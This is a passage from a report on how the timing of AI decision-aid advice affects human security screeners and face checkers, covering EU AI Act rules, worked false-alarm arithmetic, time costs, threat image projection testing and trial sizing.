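The Act's list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification, such as searching for a wanted person's face in a crowd. It excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, and its entry on border control excludes the verification of travel documents. An aid that compares a traveller with their own passport photograph would therefore usually fall outside Article 14, but one that searches a watchlist could fall within it.

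Article 14 comes closest to prescribing an order in its rule for remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, asylum and border control. The verification must follow the machine's match, but requiring two people to verify it separately doesn't determine whether they compare the faces before or after seeing the machine's score.

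These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

A limited search found no public EU or US rule on whether screeners must inspect an image before or after seeing the machine's verdict. European aviation rules do require screeners to take a break of at least 10 minutes after no more than 20 minutes of continuous image inspection, and to complete at least six hours of image training and testing every six months. Some detailed screening rules in both the EU and the US are confidential, so unpublished procedures could specify an order.

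## Which arrangement suits which screening task?

The choice depends mainly on which threats the screener and the aid each miss, how often the aid raises false alarms, and how much time the screener has. An arrangement that works well for comparing faces might work badly for screening bags, and an example with realistically rare threats shows why.

### Ten threats in 10,000 bags

Suppose 10 of 10,000 bags contain a threat, and the aid again has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.25. It raises about 2,500 alarms, 9 of them correct, and misses one threat. Suppose also that a screener working alone finds 70% of threats and rejects 5% of harmless bags, and that the screener and the aid make mistakes independently. The table gives averages over many such batches, so it includes fractions of a threat.

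| Aid's verdict | Screener's decision if working alone | Bags with a threat | Harmless bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Reject | 6.3 | 125 |
| Target | Clear | 2.7 | 2,373 |
| No target | Reject | 0.7 | 375 |
| No target | Clear | 0.3 | 7,118 |

Advice can help most with the 2.7 threats that the aid flags and the screener would miss. But the aid also flags 2,373 harmless bags that the screener would clear, so an alarm that contradicts the screener's own judgement is correct only about once in 880 times. Inspect-first can't improve those odds, and a screener who has already pressed "clear" may be even less willing to heed the alarm. A mark visible from the start might help the screener recognise the threat, which is better than asking them to trust the alarm.

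Early advice may cause the screener to miss the 0.7 threats that only the screener would find, because "no target" can cut the search short. Inspect-first can prevent those misses. It can also stop false alarms from influencing the first judgement, though the screener may still accept them later. No order helps with the 0.3 threats that both the screener and the aid would miss. Finding those takes a better aid, a more skilled screener or another check, such as random hand searches.

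Inspect-first protects 0.7 threats and puts the aid's help with 2.7 at risk. If h is the screener's hit rate and a is the aid's, the protected share of threats is h(1 − a) and the share at risk is a(1 − h). The protected share is larger only when h is greater than a, which is why the screener's own skill matters so much. This comparison doesn't settle which order is better, because the order could affect the two groups of threats to different degrees.

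### The arrangements compared

In this table, "security" marks a result from a security task, "elsewhere" marks a result from another field, and "argued" marks a claim that nobody has tested. Some of the security results come from studies that used only one order. Everything in the last column is argued.

| Arrangement | Benefit | Cost | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice-first | Moves people closer to a more accurate aid (elsewhere) | People search less of a harmless bag than without an aid (security) | Large batches of images with nobody waiting |
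| Concurrent advice | Marks help people find knives (security) | Screeners find fewer knives when some marks are misplaced (security) | Quick searches with mostly reliable marks |
| Inspect-first with a recorded decision | Novices miss fewer cancers than with concurrent marks (elsewhere) | Experts rarely change a recorded answer (elsewhere) | Screeners at least as good as the aid |
| On-demand advice | People see fewer wrong verdicts, with similar overall accuracy (security) | No correction when people feel sure and don't ask (security) | Analysts who have time and know when they need help |
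| Advice on disagreement | More right decisions when the aid is right (security) | More mistakes when the aid is wrong (security) | Accurate aids with few false alarms |
| Automated decision | Finds more explosives than on-screen alarm resolution (security) | More needless searches (security) | Aids with few false alarms, if screeners dismiss many right ones |

There is little reason to show advice first at a checkpoint, because concurrent advice gives the screener the same information without a wait. Showing advice first makes more sense for an analyst with hundreds of overhead images, who could use the verdicts to decide which to open first and how long to spend on each. The risk is that the analyst will rush through the images that have no alarm.

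Concurrent advice suits a six-second bag search because the screener has time for only one search, and a mark can guide it. It may also suit slower work if the aid can show reasons that people can check. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, asked 131 students to choose between two plans for sending an uncrewed vehicle on a mission. The aid's recommendation was right 75% of the time and always appeared with the plans. When the aid also showed the calculations behind its recommendation, students used the advice more accurately and decided faster. Labelling each recommendation "somewhat" or "highly" confident made no overall difference. This was a planning task with no image to search, so it is indirect evidence about screening.

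Inspect-first is easiest to fit into identity checks, where a first judgement takes only a few seconds. But face-recognition software is often much more accurate than the officer. Kokje and colleagues suggest showing the advice later at passport control, but they also note that with such software, rejecting correct advice is a bigger concern than accepting wrong advice. The case for inspect-first is stronger when an experienced screener works with an aid that often misses weapons the screener would recognise.

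On-demand advice depends on people asking when they need help, and they don't always. In *Is it auto or manual?*, people judged the motion of dots and could ask for a recommendation that was right either 70% or 80% of the time. They asked more often when the recommendations were more accurate, even on easy displays, where they were right about 95% of the time and hardly needed help. This evidence, too, comes from outside security screening. People comparing faces made the opposite mistake, failing to ask for help on some faces when they needed it.

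Advice on disagreement worked fairly well for faces because the aid was right in 64% of the disagreements. In the 10,000-bag example, the screener and the aid would disagree on about 2,750 bags, and the aid would be right on only 14% of them, nearly always when its advice was "no target". A designer could leave out "no target" messages after a screener has rejected a bag, since they could lead the screener to reverse a correct rejection. But the alarms would still be wrong almost every time, and screeners would soon learn to dismiss them.

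Letting the software decide is the better choice when it is accurate and screeners would mostly add errors. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024), only 10% of the face pairs were mismatches and the software made no mistakes. None of the participants matched its accuracy, and they had little insight into how well they were doing. The software won't be perfect on every set of faces, so an operator would need to test it on their own images before letting it decide.

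For bags, false alarms are the main obstacle. If every alarm in the example led to a search and the screener judged the remaining bags, the checkpoint would send 9.7 of the 10 threats to search instead of 7, but it would also search 2,872 harmless bags instead of 500. If the machine's false-alarm rate were 5%, the checkpoint would search 974 harmless bags. The National Research Council's *Quantifying the Risk of False Alarms with Airport Screening of Checked Baggage* describes the same problem with suitcases, where staff had to inspect every flagged bag by hand at considerable cost.

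### Seconds per bag

Suppose an inspection takes six seconds, so that 10,000 bags take 16.7 hours. The provisional decision replaces the usual keypress and costs nothing extra. Reading a verdict that agrees with it and confirming the decision takes 1.5 seconds, and looking again after a disagreement takes 5. If d is the share of bags on which the screener and the aid disagree, then

seconds added per bag, verdict always shown = 1.5(1 − d) + 5d

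seconds added per bag, verdict shown only on disagreement = 5d

The table gives the seconds added per bag, followed by the total for 10,000 bags.

| | Aid with 25% false alarms | Aid with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional decision on every bag, verdict always shown | 2.5 s (6.8 hours) | 1.8 s (5.1 hours) |
| Provisional decision on every bag, verdict only on disagreement | 1.4 s (3.8 hours) | 0.5 s (1.3 hours) |
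| Provisional decision and verdict on a random 5% of bags | 0.1 s (0.3 hours) | 0.1 s (0.3 hours) |

With the poorer aid, one screener could inspect about 425 bags an hour if the verdict always appeared, or 490 if it appeared only when it disagreed with the screener. At six seconds a bag, the rate would be 600. The differences from concurrent advice may be smaller in practice, because screeners also spend time examining alarms that appear with the image.

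Extra seconds at the screen can still take less staff time than extra searches. If a hand search takes two minutes, the 2,373 additional searches under an automated decision would take 79 hours of staff time. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the additional searches would take 16 hours.

Whether either delay lengthens the queue depends on which part of the checkpoint is already slowest. *Effects of baggage volume and alarm rate* (2016) found in a simulation that the number of passengers a checkpoint could handle depended strongly on the alarm rate. Sterchi and Schwaninger (2016), in *A first simulation on optimizing EDS for cabin baggage screening regarding throughput*, varied the false-alarm rate, the screeners' experience and the time needed to resolve an alarm. Neither simulation varied the order of advice and decision, but an operator could add the delay to such a model before trying a new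 order on passengers.

### What provisional decisions can reveal

An operator that records each provisional decision, the aid's verdict and the final decision can track how well screeners do before they see the advice, how often they change their decision afterwards, and which mistakes they share with the aid. For example, if the aid gets worse at recognising a new kind of knife, final decisions may stay the same because screeners are catching its mistakes. The provisional decisions would show how much the checkpoint now depends on the screeners.

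Screeners can switch too seldom or on the wrong bags, so the switch rate needs careful interpretation. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose separating these errors by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who follows the aid just as often but chooses the best cases for doing so.

We can apply a simplified version to the face-matching experiment with advice on disagreement. The aid was right in 338 of the 530 disagreements, and people switched in 231. Even if every switch had been correct, 107 mistakes would have remained. People actually made 169, so the other 62 came from switching on the wrong pairs. Some of those 62 may have been unavoidable, because the calculation assumes that an ideal person could always tell who was right. Telling people how accurate the aid is might reduce the 107, but to reduce the 62 they would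 need better ways to judge each verdict, such as practice with the aid's typical mistakes.

An operator could also combine the screener's and the machine's judgements by formula, without asking the screener to reconsider. Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues tested this with forensic examiners, students and other participants in *Individual differences in fusing the face identification decisions of humans and machines*. Combining judgements could improve or worsen accuracy, depending on the person and on the other person or machine they were paired with. An operator would therefore need each person's record before choosing a formula.

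That record is hard to build from ordinary bags at a checkpoint. A hand search reveals whether a rejected bag contained a threat, but nobody opens most of the bags that the screener clears, so threats that both the screener and the aid miss go unrecorded. The operator needs images with known contents to measure hit rates and shared mistakes.

### Testing with projected threats

Many airports already have a source of such images. Threat image projection, or TIP, inserts a recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1–4% of bags. When the screener reports a threat, the system reveals whether it was artificial. If it was, the screener checks the bag's image again with the artificial threat removed.

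*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) analysed about 1.2 million threat image projections (TIP) seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It also analysed 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more projected threats also did better in the covert tests, so TIP measures something useful. But screeners found only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for projected threats.

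This may be partly because some projections are too easy. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 professional screeners on 600 TIP images. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the items around it, which made it easier to spot. Without this flaw, the overall miss rate would have been only about one percentage point higher. The contents of the bag mattered more, as leaving out simple, uncluttered bags lowered the detection rate by about 10 points.

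The machines in the study by Buser and colleagues had no automated explosives detection, so the results concern screeners alone. Using TIP to test the screener and the aid together is supported only by argument, and it requires the aid to analyse the image that contains the projected threat. Suppose TIP adds threats to 200 of 10,000 bags. The aid from the example would flag 180 and miss 20, giving the operator 20 cases in which only the screener could catch the threat, compared with one among the real threats.

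If the aid analysed the bag before TIP added the threat, it would never mark the projected threat. It would still raise false alarms on about 50 of those bags, each time marking the wrong item in a bag that contains a threat. The aid would then look far worse than it is, and screeners would learn to distrust it.

For checked baggage, the operator can use complete recorded images, because the screener can't compare the image with the actual bag. The aid can analyse each image in advance. Including images of harmless bags also lets the operator measure false alarms, which Buser and colleagues could not do.

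### Recording only a sample

Asking for provisional decisions on a random 5% of images would take little time, but it would reveal little about any one screener. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in skill and not chance. In the first half-year of their data, a score needed 93 projected threats to reach a reliability of 0.7. The average screener saw 345 in six months, so a 5% sample would contain about 17. Their formula for changing the number of images by a factor k is

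new reliability = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

With r = 0.7 and k = 17/93, the result is about 0.3, which is far too low for deciding which screeners need more training. A sample from 400 screeners, however, would include around 6,900 projected threats, enough to estimate the workforce's average hit rate to within about one percentage point.

Asking for provisional decisions mostly on images with projected threats wouldn't fix this, because screeners would learn that the request means a threat is present. The display must also show that it is withholding the verdict, or screeners will take the missing frame to mean "no target". Screeners will then know during the search that advice is coming, and might search more or less carefully than they would alone. Comparing these provisional decisions with decisions on occasional images that never receive advice would show whether this happens.

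### Objections to recording a decision first

The extra seconds are easiest to justify where disagreements are few or the queue has slack. Token first answers are a harder problem. Because threats are so rare, a screener who pressed "clear" on every bag without looking would still have high overall accuracy. If advice appeared only on disagreement, the aid's alarms would be the only check on those bags, and any threat the aid missed would go through. An operator could catch this behaviour by watching for very short inspection times and a drop in the share of projected threats caught in provisional decisions.

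One possible remedy for resistance to correct advice is to send disagreements to another screener, who sees the image without knowing which answer came from the person and which from the software. This idea is supported only by argument, and with 2,750 disagreements in 10,000 bags, it would need a much better aid to be practical.

### What to measure before changing the order

Huegli (2021), in *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance*, concludes from the comparison of three explosives aids that the benefit of an aid depends on both its reliability and how well people do without it. An operator should therefore start with these measurements, taken separately for guns, knives and explosives where possible:

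1. The aid's hit and false-alarm rates on the operator's own images.
2. The screeners' unaided rates on the same images, and the share of threats that both miss.
3. With the current order, how often screeners reject bags after right and wrong alarms, and how many threats they find when the aid raises no alarm.
4. The time each inspection and hand search takes, and where queues form.

The trial also has to be long enough. Suppose screeners now act on 50% of correct alarms, and the operator wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. That takes about 390 flagged threats under each order, before allowing for differences between screeners. If TIP adds threats to 2% of bags and the aid flags 90% of them, each order needs about 22,000 bags to produce that many. Detecting the same improvement on threats the aid misses would take about 195,000 bags per order. With 22,000 bags, each order would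 include only about 44 of those threats, too few to show whether the new order had made screeners better or worse at catching them.
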